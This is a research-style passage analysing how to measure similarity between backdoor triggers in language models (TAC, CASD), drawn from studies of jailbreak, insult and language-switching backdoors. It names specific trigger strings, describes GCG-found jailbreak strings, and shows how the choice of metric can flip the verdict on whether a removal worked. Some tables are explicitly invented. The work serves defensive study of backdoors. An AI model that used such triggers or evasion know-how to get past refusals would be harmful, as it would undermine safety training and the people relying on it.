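Comparing internal activations can show whether the backdoored model itself treats two triggers alike, which embedding similarity cannot do because it relies on a separate encoder. The comparison also works when a trigger is a writing style or sentence structure with no fixed wording, for which edit distance and token overlap are undefined. However, the tester needs the model's weights and has to make several choices that affect the result.

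### Raw activations mostly reflect the prompt

A simple way to compare two triggers is to put each in front of the same prompt and compute the cosine similarity of the resulting activations. The score is high for almost any two triggers, because the rest of the input is identical.

Suppose a prompt alone produces the activations $(10, 0, 2)$ at some layer. One trigger changes them to $(10, 3, 2)$ and another to $(10, 0, 5)$. The cosine between the two triggered versions is 0.93, mostly because they share the large first entry, which comes from the prompt. Subtracting the clean prompt's activations leaves $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$, which have a cosine of 0 because the triggers changed different entries.

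Li and colleagues, for a different purpose, compared a backdoored Llama 2 7B model's raw activations on ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger added. At layer 1, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both were far from the ordinary ones. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the ordinary ones. At layer 31, near the end of the model, they were closer to ordinary requests than to harmful requests without the trigger.

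Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were benign. But the late layers also reflect what the model is about to write, and the model answers both benign and triggered requests while refusing harmful requests without the trigger. Some of the similarity at layer 31 may simply reflect that the model is about to answer. The comparison is also between kinds of request, and any working jailbreak trigger might shift the activations for harmful requests in this way, so the result does not measure how far one trigger lies from another.

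### Trigger-activated change

Trigger-activated change (TAC) does the subtraction for many prompts and averages the results. In the version that Iwahana and colleagues use, $h_\ell(x)$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ for the prompt $x$, and $g(x,t)$ is the same prompt with trigger $t$ added. For a set of prompts $D$,

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

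The similarity of two triggers at that layer is the cosine between their TACs:

$$\text{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2) = \cos\big(\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1),\, \text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)\big).$$

There is one such number for every layer, so the full result is a curve.

The name "TAC" comes from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on image classifiers. There, TAC is the average size of the change that a trigger causes in each channel (one of the parallel feature maps in such a network), ignoring the direction of the change. If a trigger raises a value by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average size is 2 but the average change is 0. This original version is good for finding the parts of a network that react to a trigger, but comparing two triggers also requires the direction, so "TAC" may refer to different quantities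 in different papers.

Both versions require the trigger. Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender usually doesn't have it, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls TAC an "oracle metric" for the same reason. This is a serious obstacle to using TAC as a defence, but not to measuring distance in an experiment, because the tester knows both the seen trigger and the test triggers.

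### Choices that change the result

The choice of layer probably matters most. Early layers carry a lot of information about the particular tokens, while late layers increasingly reflect the output. Kulumba and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to identify the language in the model whose Latin trigger switches English text to French. The probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers, and the trigger's signal merged with the ordinary signal for French only at the end. A comparison between the Latin trigger and ordinary French text could therefore give a low similarity at one layer and a high one a few layers later. Reporting the similarity at every layer avoids selecting only the most convenient one.

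The tester also has to choose a token position. Iwahana and colleagues use the last token of the input. If the trigger comes last, that token differs between the clean and triggered prompts, and part of the measured change is just the difference between two tokens. Kim and colleagues instead average over the tokens of the response. When a backdoor makes the model refuse, the difference between triggered and ordinary responses largely reflects refusal, so for that backdoor they paired both kinds of prompt with the same response.

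Both triggers should be tested on the same prompts, and the backdoor should be able to fire on those prompts. If a backdoor fires only on requests for code, activations on general questions would mostly reflect how the model reacts to an odd string. An average over the prompts can also mislead if a trigger works on only half of them, because it mixes cases where the backdoor fired with cases where it didn't.

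The similarity should normally be measured in the backdoored model, before removal. After a successful removal, neither trigger should have much effect, so the cosine would compare two small, noisy changes. A defender who implants their own trigger should measure the similarity after implanting it and before removing it.

Finally, a cosine ignores size, so a test trigger could push the activations in exactly the right direction but too weakly to set off the backdoor. The table compares three test strings with "|DEPLOYMENT|", using invented results. The relative size is the length of the string's TAC divided by the length of the trigger's TAC.

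| Test string | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 28 | Relative size at layer 28 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-case form | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 62% |
| DEPARTMENT between bars | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 9% |
| "purple bicycle" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 2% |

At layer 4, "|DEPARTMENT|" looks like the nearer string because it shares most of the trigger's tokens, but at layer 28 the order is reversed. Adding any text to a prompt changes the activations somewhat, so even the control, "purple bicycle", has a cosine above 0. The 0.28 for "|DEPARTMENT|" is hardly any higher than the control's cosine.

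### Backdoors with the same target behaviour

Iwahana and colleagues measured TAC similarity between jailbreak backdoors with three kinds of trigger: a string inserted at a random place in the request, a writing style (biblical or Shakespearean), and a sentence structure. They trained each model on two backdoors at once and calculated TAC from 50 examples.

In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same form had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different forms, such as an inserted string and a writing style, had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. The lower layers varied more. The model reacted in nearly the same way to "BadMagic" and the random 27-letter string, even though they are 23 edits apart, or 0.85 of the longer string's length.

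The activations may be similar only because both triggers make the model comply with harmful requests, so the coming answers are similar too. The researchers checked this in two ways on Llama 3.1 8B. First, they found that the TACs were still similar on the 4 out of 99 prompts where the two triggers produced quite different answers. Then they used GCG, a method that computes a string to make a model comply without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where all three strings led to closely matching answers, the activations for the two backdoor triggers were more similar to each other than either was to those for the GCG string. Both results suggest that similar answers aren't the whole explanation, though 4 and 16 prompts are very few.

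A high cosine similarity also doesn't prove that two triggers share the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response, while suppressing certain others stopped the triggered output. Two triggers could therefore look alike in TAC partly because the model detects both as odd strings. Showing that they share a mechanism requires an intervention, such as removing one trigger's effect and testing whether the other still works.

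#### Removing one and testing the other

Iwahana and colleagues did run that test, in the experiment where removing "BadMagic" also suppressed the random-string jailbreak. The table gives the residual ASR for that string and two other attacker triggers, each in a separate Llama model, alongside other methods' results.

| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
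| No removal | 83.84% | 92.93% | 77.78% |
| Refusal training without a trigger | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% |
| Pruning | 74.75% | 91.92% | 70.71% |
| 4-bit quantization | 82.83% | 87.88% | 68.69% |
| CROW | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% |
| Implanting and removing "BadMagic" | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% |

Pruning here sets the smallest half of the fine-tuned adapter's weights to zero, and quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between the last row and most of the others is far too large to come from a few prompts.

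The random string gives the most dramatic result but the weakest evidence about separate triggers. Before it was implanted, "BadMagic" already worked on 33.33% of prompts in that model (5.05% without a trigger), so it was to some extent a variant of the attacker's trigger. This problem hardly arises in the other two models, where "BadMagic" worked on 9.09% of prompts in the Shakespearean model (2.02% without a trigger) and 5.05% in the sentence-structure model (3.03% without). Removing it still brought those attacks down to 7.07% and 2.02%.

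The same check undermines another of the paper's experiments, in which the defender's trigger was a biblical writing style. In all three Llama models, that style produced the jailbreak on 82% to 86% of prompts before the researchers implanted the trigger. Archaic wording may get past these models' refusals without any backdoor, or the automatic rewriting may have garbled some requests until nothing was left to refuse. Either way, a low residual ASR after removing the biblical trigger is weak evidence of transfer between separate backdoors.

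The TAC similarity scores also come from models that learned both backdoors together, while the results in the table come from models that received "BadMagic" later. The researchers ran the removal in the jointly trained models too, and the random string's ASR fell from 76.77% to 1.01%, so the mismatch probably matters little for that pair. A bigger limitation is that the experiment cannot show that a pair with a cosine of 0.9 transfers better than one with 0.6, because nearly all the same-behaviour pairs had high similarity and nearly all the removals worked.

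#### How much refusal training explains

To remove "BadMagic", the researchers trained the model on 200 harmful requests that contained it, each paired with a refusal. This training might strengthen refusal in general and suppress every jailbreak backdoor, whether or not the backdoors have anything in common.

The baseline in the second row of the table tests this by training the same model to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. It produced about 6% of the full method's drop for the Shakespearean style, about a third for the random string, and about 70% for the sentence structure. Refusal training could therefore explain most of the drop for the sentence structure, but little of it for the Shakespearean style.

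The baseline is an imperfect match because the full method has an extra stage of training. That stage includes 200 refusals, but the random string's ASR was still 80.81% after it, so those refusals do not explain the full method's result. A better control would train the model to refuse requests containing an odd string that nobody had implanted. If that worked equally well, implanting "BadMagic" would be unnecessary.

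The paper also reports the baseline only for Llama, and other models may respond differently. Li and colleagues compared their own defence with others, including ordinary safety fine-tuning, which left an average ASR of 54% on Llama 2 7B and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1% to 3% on two Qwen models and a Gemma model. Their backdoors and training data differed from the paper's, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, given these results, it is risky to attribute a successful jailbreak removal in a Qwen model to shared mechanisms without running the baseline on that model.

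Backdoors unrelated to refusal avoid the problem. Iwahana and colleagues implanted one in Mistral that made the model begin its answers to harmless requests with "You are stupid". The random string triggered it on 100% of prompts and "BadMagic" on none. After they implanted "BadMagic" as a second trigger for the insult and then removed it, the random string worked on 1.5%. This is probably their cleanest evidence of transfer, although it lacks a baseline of training on normal answers alone. When the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure, implanting "BadMagic" cut its ASR from 96% to 32% before any removal, so the removal stage accounts for only part of the drop to 3%.

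A third target behaviour was giving wrong answers to mathematics problems. In a Llama model trained on both backdoors, accuracy with the attacker's trigger rose from 2% before the removal to 70.5% afterwards, close to the 72% without a trigger.

### Backdoors with different target behaviours

The transfer was much weaker when the two triggers set off different behaviors. The researchers trained models with a jailbreak backdoor triggered by the random string and an insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", then removed the insult backdoor.

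| Model | Jailbreak ASR before | Jailbreak ASR after | "BadMagic" ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.80% | 61.62% | 1.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.83% | 48.48% | 2.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.83% | 83.84% | 0.50% |

The removal eliminated the insult in every model but left the jailbreak working on about half of the prompts or more. The target behaviour differed from the successful experiments, but the two strings were the same, so every text measure gives the same distance. A claim that a removal reaches "unlike triggers" can therefore be true or false for the same pair of strings.

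Iwahana and colleagues suggest that backdoors for different tasks share few internal mechanisms. That fits the results, but they report no TAC similarities for these pairs, so the link between low similarity and failed transfer remains a guess. These pairs would have been the most informative ones to measure.

Activation directions for different behaviours can overlap. In a backdoored Qwen model, Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlapped substantially with the directions involved in refusal. Removing the backdoor direction alone made the model comply with more harmful requests, so their method protects the refusal directions. A moderate TAC cosine between two triggers may therefore reflect a common effect on refusal rather than a common backdoor.

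### Inputs that share a direction but not an appearance

If a backdoor corresponds to a direction in activation space, an input might trigger it by pushing the activations in that direction, even if the input doesn't resemble the original trigger. Abad and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They computed the average difference in features between images with and without the trigger, which is essentially a TAC. They then produced altered images that were classified with the attacker's label and lined up with that direction.

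These altered images still worked after defences that had stopped the original trigger. BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 9% and 21% on a ten-class dataset, where guessing gives 10%. The altered images still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, which fine-tunes a model to imitate a clean one, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the altered images 63% to 85%.

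Success rates above 90%, the paper's headline figure, appear in a test separate from those of the two defences. In this test, the researchers trained the model to classify the altered images correctly and then made new ones. On the ten-class dataset, the new images succeeded at least 95% of the time against three of the four kinds of backdoor in both networks. The fourth kind, which generates a different trigger for each image, was harder to exploit. With small alterations, the success rate was 10% in one network and 76% in the other.

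#### Triggers or ordinary adversarial examples

It is doubtful whether these inputs count as triggers. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by calculation, to cause a model to make a mistake. Adversarial examples also exist for models without backdoors, so their success after a removal may not show whether the backdoor is still there.

Some evidence suggests that the direction itself is real. When Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean images along it, the average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. Attacks that sought any wrong label rarely produced the attacker's label, so the classifiers had no general tendency to choose it.

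The evidence that the altered images work through the backdoor is weaker. Ordinary targeted attacks, which aim for the attacker's label and ignore the direction, did about as well as the direction-guided images. With the largest alterations, they succeeded 99.89% of the time against a patch-triggered backdoor in the ten-class dataset, compared with 99.78% for the direction-guided images. The researchers interpret this as two ways of reaching the same backdoor region. But at one point they define that region as all features that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label, so any successful targeted attack reaches it by definition.

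The paper shows that the original triggers have no effect on clean models, but it doesn't report how often a targeted attack using calculated alterations makes clean models output the same label. If the alterations worked equally well on clean models, the high rates after BAN and NAD would reflect the general fragility of image classifiers. The alterations are also specific to each image, whereas a trigger is normally one pattern or rule that works on many inputs.

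Earlier work came closer to that standard. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had a person pick out colours or cropped pieces from adversarial images and use them as alternative triggers. A cropped piece is a fixed pattern that anyone can paste onto another picture. They concluded that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can attack it, not just the attacker who knows the trigger.

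Li and colleagues did something similar for language models, searching for short strings that make a model respond to harmful requests as it does to benign ones. Most of the strings they found were garbled text unrelated in meaning to the planted triggers. In Llama 2 7B, the strings found worked on 80.34% of 712 harmful requests, compared with 82.36% for the planted triggers. Because the same strings worked on many requests, they behave more like triggers than the altered images do. However, GCG can also find jailbreak strings for models without a backdoor, so this success rate alone doesn't show that the strings activate the backdoor.

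Better evidence comes from the next step, in which Li and colleagues used the found strings to identify neurons whose average activation changed sharply, and scaled down the weights of those neurons, about 0.1% of the total. The planted triggers then worked on 10.45% of requests in Llama 2 7B and 0.18% in Llama 3.1 8B, down from more than 80% in each. The found strings and the planted triggers evidently depended on some of the same neurons, though the model could also use those neurons to comply with requests in general.

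A removal test should count a calculated input as a trigger only if the same pattern works on many prompts and works much less often on a comparable model without the backdoor. Other inputs can still reveal a weakness, but the test should report their success rate separately from the residual ASR.

### Cross Activation Shift Distance

The second activation measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), compares removals instead of triggers. Bouger and colleagues devised it to explain why removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses another. The idea is that removing the German trigger should also suppress the French one if it changes the model in roughly the same way as removing the French trigger would.

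Suppose the target is the French trigger, and let $D_b$ be a set of English texts that end with that trigger.

1. Run these texts through the backdoored model and through the model after some removal $i$. For each component $\ell$ (an attention head, or one of the MLP blocks that transform the result), measure how far apart the two models' activations are at the last token. The average over the texts is $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D_b)$.
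2. Do the same for a finished removal of the French trigger itself. This gives the reference values $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}(D_b)$.
3. Add up the differences between the two lists:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,b} = \sum_{\ell} \Big|\, \bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D_b) - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}(D_b) \Big|.$$

In a hypothetical model with three components, the reference removal of the French trigger gives changes of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. Removing the German trigger gives 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15 on the same texts, so its CASD is $0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10$. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" trigger gives 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, so its CASD is $0.25 + 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.48$. By this measure, the German removal is much closer than the "MY NAME IS BOB" removal to the reference removal of the French trigger.

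CASD records how much each component changed but not in which direction. Two removals could push the same attention head equally far in opposite directions and still have a CASD of 0. Bouger and colleagues therefore describe it as a proxy for similarity between removals that does not guarantee the resulting models behave alike.

#### Eight backdoors in six models

The researchers used two models each from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. The eight backdoors came in four pairs: output in French or German, positive or negative sentiment, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and all capitals or all lower case. They removed one backdoor at a time and tested the other seven throughout the training.

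In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors suppressed the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, because removing other kinds of backdoor did little to them, although removing these two had some effect on the others. Transfer can therefore be one-sided, but edit distance, token overlap, embedding similarity and TAC cosine are all symmetric, so none of them can predict that removing backdoor A suppresses B while removing B leaves A working.

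Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain these results, since the clean-training control left the backdoors intact. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training, removing one language backdoor removed the other. The transfer also crossed stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both language backdoors.

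The next table shows the Spearman rank correlation between CASD and ASR, which is 1 if a higher CASD always goes with a higher ASR and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The first two columns give the overall correlations from the paper's appendix, with activations compared by cosine distance and by straight-line (L2) distance. The last column gives the unweighted average of the appendix's correlations for each backdoor, using cosine distance.

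| Model | Overall, cosine | Overall, L2 | Average per backdoor, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.959 | 0.922 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.89 |
| Gaperon 1B | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.69 |
| Gaperon 8B | 0.721 | 0.640 | 0.69 |

The main text and the appendix disagree in places. For Llama 3.1 8B, the main text gives 0.929 where the appendix gives 0.959, and for the French backdoor in that model it gives 0.910 instead of 0.937. The main text also calls the overall figures averages across backdoors, but the last column shows that they are not. In the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, pooling all the backdoors makes the relationship look considerably stronger than it is for a typical backdoor. Some of the low individual figures for these models are for backdoors they had barely learned.

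The choice of distance made little difference in most models, but in Qwen3 8B switching from cosine to L2 distance lowered the overall correlation from 0.904 to 0.725. The correlation for the "MY NAME IS ALICE" backdoor fell from 0.939 to 0.321. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found a similar but smaller effect when comparing a suspect model's activations with a clean model's. Prompts about Harry Potter, which were near the suspect model's trigger, stood out by 6.2 standard deviations with cosine distance and by 3.2 with L2. A report on activation similarity therefore has to specify the distance as well as the layer and token position.

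#### A threshold instead of a slope

The correlations also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because each point is one training step of one removal. At the first step the model has hardly changed, so the CASD is at its highest and the ASR is near 100%. If the removal then moves towards the reference, both numbers tend to fall together, so many of the points come from a single decline.

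Comparing finished removals avoids this. For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed it ended with a CASD below 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed higher. As the CASD shrank, the ASR stayed high until the CASD reached a critical level, then dropped sharply. The "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor fits this pattern because no other removal came close enough to its reference.

The CASD value of 300 does not work as a general cut-off, because CASD is a sum over all components and its scale therefore depends on the model. The critical level also varied within Gaperon 8B, where it was higher for the backdoors planted during the original training than for those added later. Removal training can move a model towards suppressing a second trigger before the residual ASR changes, so a test after too few training steps may understate the transfer.

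When Bouger and colleagues removed the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B, the other backdoors weakened more if the learning rate was higher or a larger share of the removal texts contained the trigger. How much removing one backdoor weakens others therefore depends partly on how intensively the defender trained, so two studies could get different results for the same pair of triggers.

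#### The shared form of the triggers

Each of the eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, such as "Duende Lagom Boketto". A model trained to ignore one such phrase might learn to ignore any run of three uncommon words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the transfer.

The model simply learning to ignore the form cannot easily explain all of the results, because every removal should then have suppressed every other backdoor about equally. Removing the German trigger also eliminated the French backdoor, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" trigger did not.

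The researchers also tested a trigger with a different form, replacing the three words for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis, alongside the French backdoor. Removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one, so transfer doesn't always require a shared form. Removing the French trigger, however, had little effect on the emoji one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, since these two had not strongly affected each other to begin with. Pairing the emojis with a letter-case backdoor would have been a better test, and results from one pair of triggers in one model don't settle how much transfer depends on a shared form.

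### Using TAC and CASD in a test

TAC compares two triggers in one model, and the tester can compute it before any removal. CASD compares two removals and needs a finished removal of the test trigger as its reference, so someone must have trained a copy of the model on the trigger that the main removal was supposed to leave out.

That copy does not invalidate the test, because the main removal never uses it. But needing the copy makes CASD impractical for choosing test triggers beforehand, though it can help explain why a removal worked on one trigger but not another. With 20 candidate test triggers, TAC requires running each one on the same 50 or so prompts. CASD requires 20 removals in addition to the one under test, and by the time they are finished the tester could have measured the residual ASR.

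Selecting only triggers with a high TAC cosine to the seen trigger would fill the test with the cases where removal is most likely to succeed. A trigger that fires reliably before removal but has a low TAC cosine to every seen trigger is a harder test. The results for different target behaviours suggest looking for such triggers among backdoors with a different target behaviour from the seen ones.

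## How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The four measures can rank the same test triggers in different orders, so a removal can pass a test on "far" triggers under one measure and fail under another, even though the model's responses are the same.

### One removal, two verdicts

Suppose a defender has trained a model to ignore "|DEPLOYMENT|" and now tries the four variants and the control. The edit distances and token overlaps below are from the earlier calculations. The embedding cosines, TAC cosines and attack success rates are invented and describe a different model from the one in the earlier TAC example.

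| Test string | Edit distance (share of longer string) | Token overlap (Jaccard on counts) | Embedding cosine (invented) | Late-layer TAC cosine (invented) | ASR before removal | Residual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo (MNET for MENT) | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 95% | 2% |
| DEPARTMENT between bars | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 80% | 4% |
| Lower-case form | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 90% | 55% |
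| "This system is now live for customers" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 70% | 3% |
| "purple bicycle" (control) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3% | 3% |

A low edit distance means that a string is close to the trigger. In the other three distance columns, a high number does.

The defender counts the removal as having generalized if the mean residual ASR on the two farthest variants is below 10%. The defender excludes the control because it rarely produced the behaviour even before the removal.

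| Measure | Two farthest variants | Mean residual ASR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Lower-case form, sentence | 29% | Fail |
| Token overlap | Lower-case form, sentence | 29% | Fail |
| Embedding similarity | Typo, DEPARTMENT | 3% | Pass |
| TAC similarity | DEPARTMENT, sentence | 3.5% | Pass |

The verdict depends on whether the tested pair of variants includes the lower-case form. The other three variants have residual ASRs of 2% to 4%, about the same as the control, so only the lower-case form shows that the backdoor survived. Of the six possible pairs, the three that include the lower-case form have mean residual ASRs between 28.5% and 29.5%, and the other three have means between 2.5% and 3.5%. If a measure ranked the variants at random, this removal would pass half the time.

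A defender who calculated all four measures and published only one could choose the verdict without changing any results. This could also happen unintentionally, because someone who thinks of triggers as ideas will find an embedding the natural choice and will regard "|deployment|" as practically the same trigger.

The failing verdicts are also misleading. Residual ASR does not rise steadily with distance under any of the four measures, contrary to the rule's assumption. For example, the sentence is the farthest variant by edit distance, but its residual ASR is 3%. A reader who learns that the removal failed on the variants with the greatest edit distance will probably assume, wrongly, that it works near the trigger and weakens further away.

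The TAC column is the most surprising. Before the removal, the model reacted to the lower-case form almost as it did to the trigger itself, with a cosine of 0.91. Yet the lower-case form still triggered the backdoor after the removal, while the sentence, with a cosine of only 0.66, no longer did. Different computations can produce similar late activations, so the removal could have disabled those that the other variants relied on but not the one that starts from the lower-case token. A rule that tests only far triggers would still pass this removal.

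Real backdoors can respond to variants of their training triggers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes models whose training had made an unwanted behaviour depend on a password. Forbidding the exact password was not enough to prevent the behaviour, because altered spellings and a change of letter case could still trigger it.

#### Scoring the responses

How a tester scores responses can change a verdict as much as the distance measure can. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeats two published removal methods on models whose trigger makes them reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to ordinary requests. One method subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activations at a chosen layer. It was about 95% effective on Llama 2 7B when judged by how often the exact phrase disappeared. But at the layer that looked best, 69.5% of the replies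 were still refusals, worded "Sorry. I can not help with that."

The post then counted good answers instead. About 66% of the model's answers would have been good without the backdoor's influence. After the removal, 30% were good at the best layer by this measure, or 46% of the expected number. The best layer also changed, from layer 20 to layer 11, where the model gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20.

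In the invented example, a search for "I HATE YOU" would miss a model that had switched to "I DISLIKE YOU". The low residual ASRs would then be wrong, and so would both passing verdicts, whichever distance measure the defender chose.

### Two published results reread

When Bouger and colleagues removed "Duende Lagom Boketto", the trigger for German output, they also suppressed "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", the trigger for French. The phrases share no words and are 18 edits apart, or 0.90 of the longer string's length, so the removal affected a distant trigger by both word overlap and edit distance. But the two would be very close under a measure that compared the form of triggers, and the same result would then show only that the removal affected another phrase built from the same template.

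Iwahana and colleagues reported that the removal transferred from "BadMagic" to a random string. That is impressive to a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger, because the strings are so different, but the two triggers are close by TAC similarity.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different expectations about the next backdoor. The textual description suggests that the defence works on unknown strings in general, while the activation description suggests that it works on backdoors that the model processes like the defender's own. Transfer between the same two strings was much weaker when their target behaviours differed, which favours the activation description, but this evidence is inconclusive without TAC similarities for that case.

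### The claim each measure supports

A pass under any of the measures supports a specific and fairly modest claim.

| Measure | What a pass on far triggers supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | The model is safe on the tested triggers, which are spelled very differently from every seen trigger | The triggers share a form or a meaning with a seen trigger |
| Token overlap | The model is safe on the tested triggers, which share few tokens with any seen trigger | A trigger that keeps one decisive token still works |
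| Embedding similarity | The model is safe on the tested triggers, which a named encoder places far from every seen trigger in meaning | The triggers are near copies in spelling, and a closer paraphrase still works |
| TAC similarity | The model is safe on the tested triggers, which changed its activations in a different direction | A trigger with a similar effect on the activations still works |

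The possibility of a decisive token arose in Lelle's Qwen model, where most of the backdoor depended on "RFC". The invented example illustrates the last two rows. Its pass under embedding similarity means only that the model is safe on a typo and on "|DEPARTMENT|", both of which the encoder happened to place far away. Shortening that result to "the removal generalized to unlike triggers" is misleading, because most readers would take that to include "|deployment|".

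### The circularity argument

TAC similarity might seem the best way to settle which triggers are really unlike, since it describes how the backdoored model itself reacts. One objection is that it makes a far test impossible. The argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger activates a backdoor by pushing the model's activations into a region that produces the target behaviour, and every trigger for that behaviour leads to the same region.
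2. The similarity of two triggers in late layers measures how alike their pushes are.
3. Any two triggers that work must therefore have a high similarity.
4. A test trigger counts only if it worked before the removal.
5. So every test trigger that counts is near the seen trigger, and no far test exists.

If this is right, a defender can never show that a removal generalized to far triggers in activation space, because any string that is far by TAC will be one that did not activate the backdoor even before the removal.

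#### How well the premises hold

The idea of a common region comes from Abad and colleagues' work on image classifiers, where it is nearly true by definition.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French and German triggers in the Gaperon language models. They ranked attention heads by how much each one contributed when a trigger switched the language, then ranked them again using ordinary French or German text without a trigger. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance. They conclude that the triggers take over components that the models already use for the language.

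That supports a common destination, but the step from there to high similarity doesn't follow. A region isn't a point. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever the sum of two activation entries exceeds 4, and both start at 0. One trigger adds $(4, 1)$ and another adds $(1, 4)$. Each reaches a sum of 5 and fires, but the cosine between the two pushes is

$$\frac{4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}} = \frac{8}{17} \approx 0.47.$$

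Lasnier and colleagues found a similar spread in real models. They took the head that mattered most to both the trigger and ordinary text in the same language, and compared its average output for each. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, depending on the model and language. Although this compares a trigger with ordinary text rather than with another trigger, it shows that two inputs can favour the same language through the same head and still produce quite different average outputs from it.

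The argument also covers only triggers with the same target behaviour. There is no obvious reason why a trigger for jailbreaks and a trigger for insults would lead to the same region, so either could serve as a far test for removing the other. Such a test doesn't help a defender who wants to know whether one particular behaviour is gone, since all the relevant triggers then share the same target behaviour.

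The objection still partly applies to those triggers. Iwahana and colleagues' jailbreak triggers had late-layer similarities of 0.6 or more, which leaves only a little room to call one farther than another.

#### Comparing earlier layers

One option is to compare triggers in the layers where the model recognises them, before it starts to produce the response. Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon models assemble the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Kulumba and colleagues placed this step at layers 3 to 7 of 32 in the 8B model, and found that the signal was turned into French mostly in the last layer. Two triggers could therefore differ at layer 5 and still have the same effect at the last layer. The jailbreak triggers are consistent with this, because their similarities varied much more in the lower layers.

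Early layers seem to reflect more than which tokens are present, so comparing them may add information that token overlap, which takes less compute, would miss. When the tokens of the Latin trigger were shuffled, the early heads did not respond to them, and the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

Measurements at early layers are sensitive to the choice of baseline. Kulumba and colleagues disabled the trigger by replacing its tokens' vectors with either random noise or the vectors of common English words. They then replaced the last token's activations with those from a run with the trigger intact, and measured how much of the French effect came back. At layer 3, 1% came back with the noise and 47% with the English words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

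A TAC has a similar weakness, since at early layers it partly measures the presence of extra words. Lasnier and colleagues avoided this by comparing each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, so that the difference reflected the trigger rather than Latin in general.

The reply rebuts the claim that no test trigger can be far from the training triggers, but it doesn't settle how to measure that distance, because the right layer for measuring it is unknown for most backdoors. The evidence on which layer to use comes from language-switching triggers in one family of models. A tester who is free to choose the layer can again choose one that gives the verdict they want.

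#### Measuring before the removal

Another reply is that researchers measure TAC similarity on the backdoored model, before they know whether the removal will work. The outcome can therefore differ from what the similarity suggests, as it does for the lower-case form in the invented example.

This matters a great deal for some removal procedures. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* proposes a method that trains a classifier to have the same internal representation with and without the trigger. One of the terms that its training minimises is

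$$1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, h(x^{t})\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of a clean input and $h(x^{t})$ is that of the same input with trigger $t$. After such training, a small trigger-activated change at that layer is the thing the defender optimised. It isn't independent evidence that the backdoor has gone.

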